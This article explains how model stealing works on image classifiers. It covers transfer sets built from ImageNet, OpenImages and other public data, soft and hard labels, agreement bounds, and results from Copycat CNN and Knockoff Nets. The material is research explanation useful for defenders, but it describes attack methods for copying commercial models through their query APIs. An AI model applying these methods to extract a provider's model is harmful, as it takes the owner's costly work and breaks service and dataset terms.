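# Proxy datasets in model stealing: using ImageNet, BDD100k and other public data in place of private training data

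## What model stealing is and why the copier needs data

In model stealing, also called model extraction, someone copies a machine-learning model that they can use but cannot look inside. The copier sends inputs to the model, records its outputs, and trains a second model on these pairs until the two behave alike. The original is called the *victim model* and the copy the *substitute model*, though papers also call the copy a knockoff, copycat, clone or surrogate. The owner trained the victim model on a *private dataset* that outsiders never see, so the copier needs other inputs. The obvious source is public data collected for another purpose, which is called a *proxy dataset* when the copier uses it in place of the private data.

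Researchers have copied text classifiers, recommender systems and parts of driving systems in this way, but the largest share of the work is on image classifiers, which sort pictures into a fixed list of classes. Oliynyk, Mayer and colleagues (2025), in *I Stolenly Swear That I Am Up to (No) Good*, counted 97 papers that introduce methods for stealing a model's behaviour, 47 of which target image classifiers.

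Companies give copiers an opening when they sell access to their models. *A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes "machine learning as a service", in which providers such as Amazon, Google and Microsoft run models on their own computers and typically charge customers per query. The customer sees only inputs and outputs. *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs* (Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues, 2016) found that Google's minimum price was then $0.50 per 1,000 queries, so a million answers could have cost as little as $500. Building a model costs far more. *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks* (Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues, 2019) put the hardware cost of a single training run for one 340-million-parameter Google model at $61,000, excluding data and failed designs. These prices are for different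 models and years, but the gap is wide enough to explain why someone might want to copy a model instead of building one.

### Three steps, followed with one picture

The copier gathers inputs, sends each one to the victim, and stores it with the victim's answer. The stored pairs form the *transfer set*, and the number of inputs the copier can send is the *query budget*. The copier then trains the substitute on the transfer set in the ordinary way, using the victim's answers in place of labels written by people. The substitute often starts as a *pretrained network*, one that has already learned from other data.

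Suppose the victim sorts photographs of rooms into four classes: kitchen, bar, office and garage. The copier has none of the owner's photographs, and instead sends a public picture of an espresso machine. The victim might return probabilities of 0.70 for kitchen, 0.20 for bar, 0.08 for office and 0.02 for garage. This full list is called a *soft label*. Some services return only the top class, here "kitchen", which is called a *hard label*.

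The untrained substitute looks at the same picture and produces its own list, say 0.40, 0.30, 0.20 and 0.10. Training needs a number for how far apart the two lists are, and the usual choice is the cross-entropy loss. With p for the victim's probabilities and q for the substitute's:

H(p, q) = −Σ pₖ ln qₖ

For the espresso machine this gives −(0.70 ln 0.40 + 0.20 ln 0.30 + 0.08 ln 0.20 + 0.02 ln 0.10), or about 1.057. The loss cannot fall to zero. Its lowest possible value is 0.852, which the substitute reaches when its list equals the victim's. A training step then changes the substitute's internal weights so as to lower the loss. The pressure on the raw score of each class, before the network converts scores into probabilities, is simply p − q:

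| Class | Victim (p) | Substitute (q) | Pressure from the soft label | Pressure from the hard label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kitchen | 0.70 | 0.40 | +0.30 | +0.60 |
| Bar | 0.20 | 0.30 | −0.10 | −0.30 |
| Office | 0.08 | 0.20 | −0.12 | −0.20 |
| Garage | 0.02 | 0.10 | −0.08 | −0.10 |

Training on the hard label lowers the score for "bar" more than for any other class, although the victim ranked it second. The soft label preserves the ranking, including the information that an espresso machine is stronger evidence of a bar than of a garage. After enough training steps, the substitute might output 0.65, 0.22, 0.10 and 0.03, for a loss of 0.859, very near the minimum. The copier repeats this over thousands of pictures.

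Nowhere in the calculation did the picture's true label appear. It could not have, since "espresso machine" is not one of the victim's classes.

### Distillation, and what the copier lacks

The training step comes from a legitimate technique called *distillation*, which means training one model to reproduce the outputs of another, usually so that a small network that needs less compute can replace a large one. Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015), in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, gave the technique that name and argued that much of what a network has learned is in the probabilities it gives to wrong answers. For example, a picture of a BMW has a tiny chance of being mistaken for a garbage truck, but a far smaller chance of being mistaken for a carrot. To make such small probabilities large enough to affect training, they divide the network's raw scores by a number T, the "temperature",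 before converting them to probabilities, which makes the probabilities more even.

Their tests used MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits. A large network made 67 errors on the test images, and a smaller one trained alone made 146. When the smaller network was also trained to match the large one's soft labels, it made 74.

Then they removed every 3 from the transfer set. The small network had never seen a 3, but it still recognised 877 of the 1,010 threes in the test images. Most of its mistakes came from a badly set bias for or against answering "3", and once they corrected that, it recognised 98.6% of them. So a student can learn a class from its teacher's answers on examples of other classes. These conditions were more favourable than those facing someone who copies a model with unrelated pictures, because the other examples were still handwritten digits from the same collection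 and the researchers chose the correction by looking at the test results.

Someone distilling their own model has the original training images and the true labels, so they can add a second loss term that rewards correct answers. They can also read the raw scores and set the temperature. A copier has no private data, no true labels for the victim's task and no view of the victim's internals. *Knockoff Nets* (Orekondy, Schiele and Fritz, 2018) treats distillation as the special case of stealing in which the copier has all of these. The lack of temperature control is the easiest to work around. Jagielski and colleagues raise the returned probabilities to the power 1/T and rescale them to sum to one. With T = 1.5, the espresso machine's label softens to roughly 0.57, 0.25, 0.13 and 0.05.

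### Doing the job well and giving the same answers

Papers on model stealing often report two scores. *Relative accuracy* is the substitute's accuracy on the victim's task divided by the victim's accuracy on the same test images. *Agreement*, which many papers call fidelity, is the share of inputs on which the two models give the same answer, right or wrong.

Suppose a victim model classifies the first eight of ten test images correctly. One substitute gets images three to ten right, so its relative accuracy is 1.0, but it agrees with the victim on only six images. Another substitute reproduces the victim's two mistakes exactly, which gives it the same relative accuracy but 100% agreement. A third gets all ten right, for a relative accuracy of 1.25 and 80% agreement. Tramèr and colleagues had already noted that a copy can beat the victim on the true labels and still match it poorly.

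The score that matters depends on the copier's purpose. A thief who wants a free room classifier cares about accuracy and would prefer a copy without the victim model's mistakes. Someone who wants to use the copy to find inputs that fool the original needs it to make the same mistakes.

Randomness in training also makes high agreement harder to get, whatever data the copier uses. Jagielski and colleagues measured this on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small clothing pictures on which their models reached about 90% accuracy. When they repeated the extraction with different random starting weights and a different order of training examples, the resulting models agreed on 93.4% of test images. Fixing both sources of randomness raised agreement only to 93.7%, because the graphics processor's arithmetic still varies between runs. On inputs of random noise, agreement was 60.2% with neither source fixed.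 An agreement of 90% on a comparable task would therefore be weak evidence against a proxy dataset, because the private data might do little better.

### Why public pictures can replace private ones

Most of what goes into a model is easy to get. Network designs are public, anyone can rent computing power, and pretrained networks are free to download. But Correia-Silva, Berriel and colleagues (2018) point out in *Copycat CNN* that the private dataset is expensive to create and that its owner does not let outsiders use it. Jagielski and colleagues worked with an extreme case, an image classifier that its makers had trained on a billion Instagram pictures.

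Much of the cost of a dataset lies in labelling, however, and the victim model does that for the copier. Correia-Silva and colleagues discard any labels that come with public pictures. Jagielski and colleagues did the same when they sent ImageNet, a public collection of photographs, to the Instagram-trained classifier. They trained a network on a tenth of ImageNet's pictures, once with the original human labels and once with the victim's answers, and counted a prediction as correct if the true class was among the network's top five. The network scored 83.5% with the human labels and 84.8% with the victim's answers. With all the pictures, the scores were 93.7% and 94.3%. The victim's answers were therefore slightly better for training than the human labels. The network was tested only on ImageNet's own classes, so the experiment shows that the victim's answers can replace human labels, but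 not whether pictures from outside the task would work.

Early work on model stealing hardly needed a dataset, because Tramèr and colleagues mostly attacked small models whose parameters they could solve for. A logistic regression passes a weighted sum of its d input values through a fixed curve, so each returned probability yields one linear equation in d + 1 unknowns, and d + 1 random inputs reveal the whole model. They needed 41 queries on average. A deep network has millions of parameters and can't be solved this way. Trying every input is also infeasible, since a colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels holds 150,528 values with 256 settings each. In *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* (2016), Papernot, Jha and colleagues sent a digit classifier random noise, but the substitute models they trained on its answers failed to learn, probably because noise looks nothing like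 the inputs the victim was built for. They succeeded by starting with a few task images and repeatedly adding versions shifted slightly in the direction that most changed the substitute's answer. Their substitutes reached 81.2% accuracy starting from 150 MNIST test images and 67.0% from 100 digits they drew on a laptop trackpad, compared with about 95% for the victim. That was enough to find inputs that fool the victim, which was their goal, but poor for a working copy. In 2018, Copycat CNN and Knockoff Nets removed the need for task data by sending large collections of unrelated photographs instead.

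### The main public collections

ImageNet is the usual proxy dataset. It contains pictures gathered from the web for the concepts in WordNet, a dictionary-like database of English. The full collection holds 14,197,122 images in 21,841 categories, according to project figures copied by the University of Central Florida. Most papers use the name for a smaller version, ILSVRC-2012, which comes from a 2012 recognition contest and has 1,000 classes of objects and animals. ImageNet lists 1,281,167 training images for this version, which papers round to 1.2 or 1.3 million, plus 50,000 for validation and 100,000 for testing. The project does not own the copyright in the pictures, and it requires people who request access to agree to use the database only for non-commercial research and education, so a firm that used it to build a substitute for sale would break those terms.

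OpenImages is larger and has a looser licence. Orekondy and colleagues count 9.2 million images from the photo-sharing site Flickr in version 4. *Creative Commons Biometrics* (Harvey, 2022) lists it among the datasets built from Creative Commons pictures, which their photographers have released for reuse. According to a copy of the licence notice on the note-sharing site Scrapbox, Google licenses its annotations under CC BY 4.0 and lists the images as CC BY 2.0. Both licences allow commercial use with credit. Google does not guarantee the licence status of any image and tells users to check for themselves.

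COCO (Common Objects in Context) is much smaller. It dates from 2014 and consists of everyday scenes from Flickr. Harvey and LaPlace (2021) count 328,000 images. UCF gives 330,000, with more than 200,000 labelled, and lists 80 categories of object and 91 of "stuff" such as sky or grass. COCO pictures typically show several objects, so researchers use the dataset mainly for object detection, which means finding and naming each thing in a scene. The annotations have a CC BY 4.0 licence, while the images are subject to Flickr's terms of use, according to the notice reproduced on the dataset-hosting site Hugging Face.

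BDD100k shows only the view from a car. When the University of California, Berkeley released it in 2018, The Robot Report wrote that it contained 100,000 videos of about 40 seconds each, from some 50,000 trips across the United States. In Robohub's *BDD100K*, the makers credit the company Nexar for its help and name an industry consortium, Berkeley DeepDrive, as sponsor. The licence, which the data-labelling company Scale AI reproduces, allows free educational, research and not-for-profit use and treats commercial use separately. Many researchers use only the still images, one from the tenth second of each video. Voxel51, a maker of dataset software, lists classification, detection and segmentation labels for these images. At 30 frames a second, the other 1,199 of every 1,200 frames have no such labels. A copier can send these other frames to the victim too, but neighbouring frames look so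 alike that most would add little.

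## How a public dataset can relate to the private one, and what each relation guarantees

How well any of these collections can replace a private dataset depends on what the two have in common. The table uses the earlier example of a classifier of kitchens, bars, offices and garages to show six cases, from the best, where the copier has the private dataset itself, to the worst, where the proxy dataset has no connection to it.

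| Relation | What the copier sends |
|---|---|
| Identical data | The owner's training photographs |
| Closed world | Pictures from a huge pool that includes the owner's photographs |
| Fragment | A few of the owner's photographs |
| Two samples of one source | Other photographs from the estate agency that supplied the owner |
| Shared classes, different pictures | Strangers' photographs of kitchens, bars, offices and garages |
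| No relation | Photographs of birds |

A real copier rarely knows which row applies because the private dataset is secret, but researchers know because they train the victim themselves. Orekondy and colleagues trained four victims: Caltech256, which recognises 256 kinds of object; CUBS200, for 200 bird species; Indoor67, for 67 kinds of indoor scene; and Diabetic5, for five grades of a diabetic eye disease. For the closed world, they mixed the training pictures of all four with ImageNet and part of OpenImages, giving a pool of 2.2 million images. Their term "open world" covers the last two rows of the table, where the copier sends only ImageNet or OpenImages pictures and any overlap with the private data is accidental.

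Fragments of the private dataset appear mostly in work on fooling a classifier. *D-ADD* (2025), a paper on defending against model stealing, describes attacks that start from a small number of the victim's training images and make more by repeatedly adding changes too small to see. The copies classify much less accurately than those made by other methods, because they are meant to locate the boundaries between the victim's classes.

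Researchers can get two samples from one source by splitting a dataset. *Model Stealing Through the Lens of Model Multiplicity* (2026) gives 60% of each dataset to the victim and 20% to the copier, and keeps 20% for testing. This favours the copier, whose pictures differ from the private ones only by chance. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 are more loosely related. Both contain tiny colour pictures that look similar, but their classes are different, with 10 in the first and 100 in the second. Truong, Walls and colleagues (2020) point out in *Data-Free Model Extraction* that both are subsets of a larger collection called TinyImages.

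Correia-Silva and colleagues had used a coarser division in 2018, between problem-domain data, which show the sort of thing the victim model classifies, and non-problem-domain data, which are arbitrary pictures. Because this division is based on subject matter, it doesn't distinguish a pool that contains the private pictures from one that merely resembles them. It is also unclear for a collection as broad as ImageNet, which is arbitrary as a whole but includes many pictures relevant to almost any everyday task.

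### Counting shared classes

Orekondy and colleagues put a number on the relation by comparing class names. If K is the set of the victim's classes and Z the set of classes in the proxy dataset, the *label overlap* is the percentage of the victim's classes that also occur in the proxy dataset:

100 × |K ∩ Z| / |K|

For Caltech256 and ImageNet the overlap is 42%, so about 108 of the 256 classes occur in both. The other victims have much less in common with the public collections:

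| Victim | Classes | Overlap with ImageNet | Overlap with OpenImages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caltech256 | 256 | 42% (about 108 classes) | 44% (about 113) |
| Indoor67 | 67 | 15% (about 10) | 6% (about 4) |
| CUBS200 | 200 | 1% (2) | 0.5% (1) |
| Diabetic5 | 5 | 0% | 0% |

ImageNet can help in copying the bird classifier despite an overlap of only 1%, because it has many photographs of birds whose species are not on the victim's list, and these still show beaks, wings and plumage. Orekondy and colleagues tried a procedure that used the victim's outputs to learn which ImageNet classes to draw from. Of its top 30 classes for the bird classifier, 16 were birds and 14 were other animals, such as tree frogs and leopards. Whether two classes count as shared also depends on how strictly one compares their names. For example, the victim has a class for the dark-eyed junco, while ImageNet has one called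 simply "junco".

The formula can also be too optimistic. It divides by the number of the victim's classes, so adding irrelevant pictures to a pool never lowers the score. The pool of 2.2 million images has 100% overlap with the eye-disease classifier, although nearly all of it has nothing to do with eyes. Two classes with the same name can also contain very different pictures, such as estate agents' wide shots of kitchens in one dataset and close-ups of cooking in the other.

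Truong and colleagues instead compare datasets along three axes. The first is the feature space, which includes basic format such as the number of pixels and colour channels. The second is the overall distribution of inputs, meaning how often each kind of picture occurs. The third is the distribution within each class, which is where the two sorts of kitchen differ. The copier can't compute label overlap or any of these without knowing the private dataset, so they are useful for explaining a result afterwards.

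### What inclusion guarantees

If the pool contains the private data, agreement on the pool does imply something about agreement on the private data. Suppose a share *a* of the pool follows the private distribution, meaning the owner's kind of pictures in the owner's proportions. Let D_pool be the share of pool pictures on which substitute and victim give different top answers. Let D_private be the same figure for the private distribution, and D_rest for everything else. Then

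D_pool = a · D_private + (1 − a) · D_rest

The last term cannot be negative, so D_pool is at least a · D_private. Dividing by *a* gives the guarantee:

D_private ≤ D_pool / a

If half the pool is private data and the victim and the substitute disagree on 1% of the pool, they disagree on at most 2% of the private data. The substitute is right wherever the victim is right and the two agree, so its accuracy on that data is at most two percentage points below the victim's.

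The guarantee weakens quickly as the pool grows. CUBS200 has about 6,000 training photographs, which is 0.27% of a pool of 2.2 million. A disagreement of 1% on the pool then gives an upper limit of 367% on the bird photographs, which has no effect because 1% of the pool is 22,000 pictures and could include all 6,000 of them. To guarantee at most 10% disagreement on the birds, the copier would have to reduce disagreement on the pool to 0.027%, or about one picture in 3,700.

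Inclusion also barely improves the transfer set if the copier picks pictures at random. Of 60,000 random draws, only about 164 would be the owner's bird photographs, fewer than one for each species. Even so, the substitute that Orekondy and colleagues trained on 60,000 such draws reached 0.89 of the victim's accuracy. The formula describes the worst case, in which the substitute's mistakes fall where they matter most, and training doesn't particularly tend to produce that. The pool also contained other birds, from ImageNet and OpenImages. A copier who can pick out the relevant pictures raises *a*, which improves both the guarantee and the transfer set.

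If the pool contains the 6,000 actual photographs, the formula limits disagreement on those photographs, but not on the wider distribution they came from. The copier wants a substitute that works on new photographs of birds, so the substitute has to generalise, like any trained model.

### Fragments and samples of the same source

A fragment reverses the inclusion, so the copier's pictures lie inside the private distribution. Mohri's *Advanced Machine Learning* describes a close counterpart in learning theory called "sample bias correction", where one rule labels all the data and every training input could also occur in the target data, though perhaps at a different rate. The copy can fail on whatever the fragment leaves out. Suppose kitchens and bars make up 70% of the private distribution and the copier has photographs of nothing else. A copy that matches the original model perfectly on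 kitchens and bars could still disagree with it on up to 30% of the distribution, because it could get every office and garage wrong.

Nayak, Mopuri and Chakraborty (2020), in *Effectiveness of Arbitrary Transfer Sets for Data-free Knowledge Distillation*, measured this effect in a distillation experiment, where the original model is the *teacher* and the copy the *student*. They always used about 10,000 of the teacher's own CIFAR-10 training pictures, but took them from different numbers of classes:

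| Classes in the transfer set | Student's accuracy on all ten classes |
|---|---|
| 2 | 19.56% |
| 4 | 34.50% |
| 6 | 46.08% |
| 8 | 58.94% |
| 10 | 71.24% |

The test pictures are spread evenly over ten classes, so a student that never predicts a class missing from its training data can score at most 20% after training on two classes, 40% after four, and so on. All the scores stay below these ceilings, so they give no evidence that the students learned the missing classes. Hinton and colleagues' student did learn to recognise a digit it had never seen, but recognising digits is a simpler task.

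A public dataset has no systematic gap of this kind if it is a random fragment of the private one, or if both are random samples of one source. In both cases the copier can estimate agreement on the private distribution by holding back some queries as a test. With 10,000 held-back pictures, the standard statistical bound (Hoeffding's inequality) puts the measured disagreement within 1.4 percentage points of the true figure with 95% confidence. No other relation short of having the private data gives the copier such a direct check, but the check depends on knowing that the two samples have the same source.

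### Guarantees without inclusion

For other datasets, the simplest guarantee uses the *total variation distance*. This is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to any one set of pictures. It is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with nothing in common. The pictures on which substitute and victim disagree are one such set, so their share cannot differ between the two distributions by more than this distance:

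D_private ≤ D_proxy + TV

Suppose the private pictures are 40% kitchens, 30% bars, 20% offices and 10% garages, while the proxy dataset has 25% of each. Suppose also that the pictures within each category have the same distribution in both datasets. The total variation distance is then half the sum of the absolute differences, (0.15 + 0.05 + 0.05 + 0.15) / 2 = 0.20. If the models disagree on 1% of the proxy pictures, they disagree on at most 1% + 20% = 21% of the private ones.

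Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, prove a bound of this form for two-class classifiers, except that their distance is twice the total variation. Their bound, like the one in Tian's *Lecture 2* (2024), also has a term for conflicting labels, which matters when different people label the two datasets and disagree. Ben-David and colleagues expect this term to be small in practice. In their example, a spam filter learns from one group of users and then serves a new user. They assume that users generally agree on what counts as spam, so the difficulty is that each user receives different email. In model stealing the term is zero, because the victim labels the proxy pictures and is also the standard of comparison on the private ones. This holds even when the victim's labels are absurd, so a picture of a heron that it labels a garage is still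 a correct training example for the copier.

The distance term is a bigger problem. If no picture could occur in both datasets, total variation is 1, and the bound allows the models to disagree on every private picture. The bound is still loose when private data make up part of the pool. If they make up half, the distance can be as high as 0.5, so a 1% disagreement on the pool gives a limit of 51% on the private data, compared with 2% from the inclusion formula.

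Total variation is so strict because it considers every possible set of pictures, including sets on which no two realistic networks would differ. Ben-David and colleagues therefore consider fewer sets. Let H be the family of functions that the substitute could become, for instance all the possible weight settings of one network design. Any two members h and h′ disagree on some pictures. The *HΔH-divergence* is twice the largest gap, over all such pairs, between how often they disagree on the proxy data and how often they disagree on the private data:

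d = 2 · max |Pr_proxy(h ≠ h′) − Pr_private(h ≠ h′)|

The bound then becomes

D_private ≤ D_proxy + d/2 + λ

Here λ is the smallest disagreement with the victim, summed over the two datasets, that any member of H can achieve. A large λ means that no network of the substitute's design could match the victim on both kinds of picture at once. If the victim belongs to H, as when the copier uses the same network design, λ is zero.

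This version can guarantee agreement even when the two datasets share no pictures. In an artificial example, every network in H first converts its input to greyscale, and the proxy dataset consists of greyscale copies of the private colour photographs. The datasets have no picture in common, so total variation is 1. But every network in H gives the same output for a photograph and its greyscale copy, so the HΔH-divergence is 0. If the victim also belongs to H, λ is 0 too, and agreement on the proxy pictures carries over completely to the private ones. A victim that uses colour could answer differently on a photograph and its greyscale copy, and λ would then be above 0. The guarantee therefore depends on whether the substitute could match the victim on the proxy pictures and still differ from it on the private ones.

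A family of large networks is usually flexible enough to contain pairs that agree on nearly all the proxy pictures and differ on nearly all the private ones, which pushes d/2 close to 1. Estimating the divergence is also impractical, because it takes unlabelled samples from both datasets and the copier has none from the private one. The estimate also needs a safety margin that depends on H's VC dimension, which is the largest number of inputs that the family can label in every possible way. With a VC dimension of one million, which isn't high for networks with tens of millions of weights, the margin in Ben-David and colleagues' theorem stays above 1 until each sample has roughly 670 million pictures.

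Their theorem, including this margin, covers only two classes, although the reasoning about disagreement works for any number. *Domain Adaptation*, which builds on earlier work by Ben-David and colleagues, replaces their divergence with a "discrepancy distance" that works with many kinds of loss function, so the approach isn't limited to counting how often top answers differ. None of this yields a usable forecast for a deep network and an unrelated public dataset. Zhao and colleagues concluded in a 2025 survey that existing theory can't quantify the fundamental limits of how far a model can be copied.

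### Why unrelated pictures can still work

Copying can succeed even when a bound guarantees nothing. Tramèr and colleagues copied logistic regressions using random inputs that did not have to resemble the private data. Neither bound accounts for this, because both measure only whether the top answers differ, without using the probabilities.

The copier can't solve for a deep network's weights in this way, but the probabilities still help. Each soft label from the 200-class bird classifier contains 199 independent numbers, even when the picture shows no bird, so 60,000 labels contain almost 12 million. The classifier might give a photograph of a sofa a slightly higher probability for one sparrow species than for another because of the sofa's colour and texture, which also help distinguish real sparrows.

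Unrelated photographs also share low-level features. The early layers of an image network respond to edges and colour contrasts, which occur in practically every photograph. *The Augmented Image Prior* (Asano and Saeed, 2021) cites earlier findings that networks can learn these features from few real images or none. It is harder to explain how a student's later layers learn to combine features into recognisable objects without seeing those objects.

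Outside the literature on stealing, several distillation studies from 2020 and 2021 tested how well unrelated pictures can replace the original training data. Nayak and colleagues distilled a CIFAR-10 classifier, whose classes are animals and vehicles, using pictures of house numbers and celebrity faces. The teacher's accuracy was 83.03%, and a student trained with the original pictures reached 81.78%. A student trained with only house numbers and faces reached 75.87%, and adding fruit and vegetables raised this to 76.33%. The gap is surprisingly small, though CIFAR-10 has just ten classes and its pictures are only 32 pixels wide.

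Beyer, Zhai and colleagues (2021), in *Knowledge distillation*, got a weaker result on a finer task. Their teacher recognised 37 breeds of cat and dog, and they trained a student on the breeds the teacher assigned to pictures of food. The student classified real pets with about 30% accuracy, where guessing would give under 3%. It had learned something about pets, but far too little to be a working copy. The larger number of food pictures, about 68,000 for training against 3,312 of pets, did not make up for the mismatch. With ImageNet pictures, some of which show cats and dogs, the student did as well or almost as well as with the pet pictures, although it could need much longer training.

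Asano and Saeed went furthest, using a single photograph. They cut a busy city scene, up to 2,560 by 1,920 pixels, into many patches, which they rotated, distorted, recoloured and blended. The teacher was an ImageNet classifier with 69.5% accuracy. A larger student, trained from scratch on the teacher's outputs for these patches, reached 69.0% on ImageNet's 1,000 classes, almost none of which appear in the photograph. In a similar CIFAR-10 experiment, they mapped the student's internal representations and found the patches clustered in the middle, with the real test images around the outside. So the student was extrapolating to a region its training data did not cover, where the bounds give no guarantee.

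Their experiments also test the explanation based on soft labels. When the student received only the teacher's top class (a hard label), its accuracy on ImageNet fell from 69.0% to 43.8%. In smaller experiments it fell from 68.69% to 60.75% on CIFAR-100, but only from 93.32% to 91.89% on CIFAR-10. The full ranking therefore seems to matter more when there are more classes. But 43.8% is hundreds of times better than guessing, so soft labels can't be the whole explanation. Hard labels also show where the teacher's answer changes from one patch to the next, and with enough patches this reveals a good deal about its decision boundaries.

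### Which unrelated pictures work

"Unrelated" covers everything from street scenes to static, and the choice makes a large difference. Asano and Saeed repeated their CIFAR-100 experiment with five source images:

| Source image | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Random noise | 69.30% | 19.50% |
| Space telescope picture | 88.18% | 39.68% |
| Bridge | 92.24% | 57.87% |
| City | 93.13% | 64.85% |
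| Animals | 93.28% | 66.12% |

Highly detailed pictures did best. On ImageNet, the student trained on the noise image reached 0.1% accuracy, which is chance level for 1,000 classes. This fits the failure of random noise in Papernot and colleagues' early attempt to copy a digit classifier, and it suggests that the low-level structure of real photographs accounts for much of the student's accuracy.

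Related data still did better in a fair comparison. Asano and Saeed report that patches of the city scene outperformed patches of 1,000 ImageNet pictures, but the two experiments had different teachers. With the same teacher and student designs and 50 passes through the data, the city scene gave 45.6%, patches of 1,000 ImageNet pictures gave 50.9%, and the same pictures left whole gave 62.5%. The gap is much smaller when the public data is close to the private data. A CIFAR-10 student trained on CIFAR-100 pictures reached 94.51%, compared with 95.26% for one trained on CIFAR-10.

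Nayak and colleagues instead emphasise how the teacher's predictions are spread over its classes. Their teachers assigned most arbitrary pictures to a few classes, so the student had few training examples from the others. To correct this, they keep a candidate picture only if the class the teacher predicts for it still has room, so that all the classes end up about equally full. With random noise as input, this raised the student's accuracy from 81.62% to 92.88% on handwritten digits and from 14.38% to 31.30% on CIFAR-10. Balance is the likely cause, since the inputs were noise both with and without balancing.

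Their larger gains are harder to interpret. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose from 40.46% with house numbers alone to 64.90% when they balanced the classes by adding pictures from TinyImageNet, a small version of ImageNet. But TinyImageNet alone, without balancing, gave 66.94%, so the better pictures could account for the entire gain. Balancing a set that started from TinyImageNet raised accuracy to 70.58%, which suggests that balancing has a real but smaller effect.

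A copier would find it hard to repeat these results, because distillers can query their own teacher as often as they like. Nayak and colleagues' method uses a query even for each picture it rejects. Beyer and colleagues show the teacher and student the same newly cropped and blended version of a picture at every pass, and they found that reusing one stored answer per picture worked much worse. A thousand passes over 3,312 pictures would take 3.3 million queries, 55 times the 60,000 that Orekondy and colleagues used. Asano and Saeed train their student the same way.

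The benefit of very long training may also be specific to images. *Distillation Scaling Laws* (2025) tested it on language models and found that, with a large amount of text and the best teacher, distillation only matched ordinary training on the same text. With other teachers it did worse. This does not overturn the vision studies, because the experiments did not involve unrelated inputs, and someone copying an image classifier has no true labels to train on instead. But the vision studies' success with long training can't be assumed for text.

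## ImageNet as a stand-in: the experiments on image classifiers

Three studies from 2018 and 2019 tested whether an attacker could copy an image classifier using a fixed set of public photographs and one answer from the classifier for each. These studies are still the main evidence that ImageNet can replace a private dataset.

### Copycat CNN: millions of pictures, top answers only

Correia-Silva and colleagues copied three victim models using 3,297,259 pictures from ImageNet and 123,403 from COCO. The victims returned only their top class for each picture. The first victim sorted faces into seven expressions, the second sorted the small CIFAR-10 pictures into nine kinds of animal and vehicle, and the third detected whether a satellite picture showed a pedestrian crossing.

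For each victim they also gathered a smaller set of task images from a different source than the private data. For example, the crossings victim was trained on European images, so its task images came from America and Asia. A network trained on these images with their original labels served as the baseline, since someone could build it without stealing anything. The table compares it with three substitutes trained on the victim's outputs.

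| Training data | Expressions | Objects | Crossings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private data (the victim) | 88.7% | 95.3% | 95.8% |
| Task images, original labels (the baseline) | 82.5% | 82.1% | 92.8% |
| Task images, victim's answers | 83.4% | 90.0% | 94.9% |
| Unrelated pictures, victim's answers | 83.0% | 94.0% | 95.0% |
| Unrelated pictures, then task images, victim's answers | 87.4% | 94.0% | 95.1% |

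Trained only on unrelated images, the substitutes reached at least 93.7% of the victim's accuracy. Adding task images raised this minimum to 98.6%, but nearly all of the gain was on facial expressions. The other two tasks gained 0.1 points or nothing.

The unrelated pictures beat the baseline on all three tasks, though by only half a point on expressions. Part of the 12-point lead on objects comes from a difference in source, because the baseline learned from STL-10, while the victim's training pictures and the test pictures both came from CIFAR-10. The victim's answers seem to make up for some of that difference. A substitute trained on the same STL-10 pictures scored 90.0% with the victim's answers and 82.1% with the original labels.

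The public data was also not entirely "unrelated" to every task. ImageNet contains many animals and vehicles, so the object task hardly tests unrelated data. In the expressions task, the substitute started from a network that could already recognise faces, and the researchers converted the public pictures to grey to match the mostly grey face photographs, which improved the result by about two points. Satellite pictures of crossings are the furthest from ordinary photographs, but that task has only two classes, so random guessing would get 50% right, a relative accuracy of 0.52.

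Correia-Silva and colleagues sent every picture in the pool to the victim, although a survey by Zhao and colleagues credits their method with "careful query selection". In an early trial, Correia-Silva's team tried to even out the classes by discarding more than 40% of the pictures after the victim had labelled them. This didn't help, and they suspected that the loss of pictures had cancelled any benefit. They named the small number of classes as the main limitation of their work and suggested trying hundreds or thousands of classes.

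### Knockoff Nets: 60,000 random pictures

Orekondy and colleagues studied a harder case, in which the victims distinguish up to 256 classes and the copier can make only 60,000 queries, less than a fiftieth of the earlier budget. But their copier received full soft labels. Oliynyk and colleagues argue that two attacks can be meaningfully compared only if both assume the copier has the same knowledge, so the scores from Orekondy's study and the earlier one shouldn't be ranked against each other.

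The victim and substitute were both ResNet-34s, a standard image network with 34 layers. Both started from weights pretrained on ImageNet, which may have helped the copier. The copier picked its query pictures at random. The paper also has an adaptive method that uses the victim's earlier answers to choose the next query. The table gives each substitute's accuracy on the victim's test pictures, with relative accuracy in brackets.

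| Victim | Victim's own accuracy | Copied with the private data | Copied with a pool that includes the private data | Copied with ImageNet | Copied with OpenImages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caltech256 (objects) | 78.8% | 82.6% (1.05) | 76.6% (0.97) | 75.4% (0.96) | 73.6% (0.93) |
| CUBS200 (birds) | 76.5% | 70.3% (0.92) | 68.3% (0.89) | 68.0% (0.89) | 65.6% (0.86) |
| Indoor67 (rooms) | 74.9% | 74.4% (0.99) | 68.3% (0.91) | 66.5% (0.89) | 69.9% (0.93) |
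| Diabetic5 (retina scans) | 58.1% | 54.3% (0.93) | 48.9% (0.84) | 47.7% (0.82) | 47.0% (0.81) |

Using ImageNet instead of OpenImages never changes the stolen model's relative accuracy by more than 0.04. Orekondy and colleagues conclude that any large and diverse set of images makes a good transfer set.

Relative accuracy compares the substitute with the victim, but the private-data column is a better baseline for measuring the accuracy lost by using a proxy dataset, because it shows what the same copying procedure achieves with the private data. On birds, the ImageNet substitute is 8.5 points below the victim, but the private-data substitute is also 6.2 points below, so replacing the private photographs with ImageNet accounts for only 2.3 points. On Caltech256, comparison with the victim understates the loss. The ImageNet substitute has a relative accuracy of 0.96, but it is 7.2 points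 below the private-data substitute, which beat the victim by 3.8 points. Orekondy and colleagues attribute this unusual relative accuracy above 1.0 to the soft labels, which discourage a network from fitting its training examples too closely.

Copying with the private bird photographs also took fewer queries. There are only about 6,000 of them, and ImageNet came within 2.3 points using ten times as many images. A copier who pays per query might care more about the extra queries than about the lost accuracy.

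The retina result is weaker than its ratio of 0.82 suggests. The test set had 200 scans for each of five grades, so random guessing would score 20%. The victim scores 38.1 points above that and the substitute 27.7, a ratio of 0.73. For birds, where guessing would score 0.5%, the same correction barely changes the ratio.

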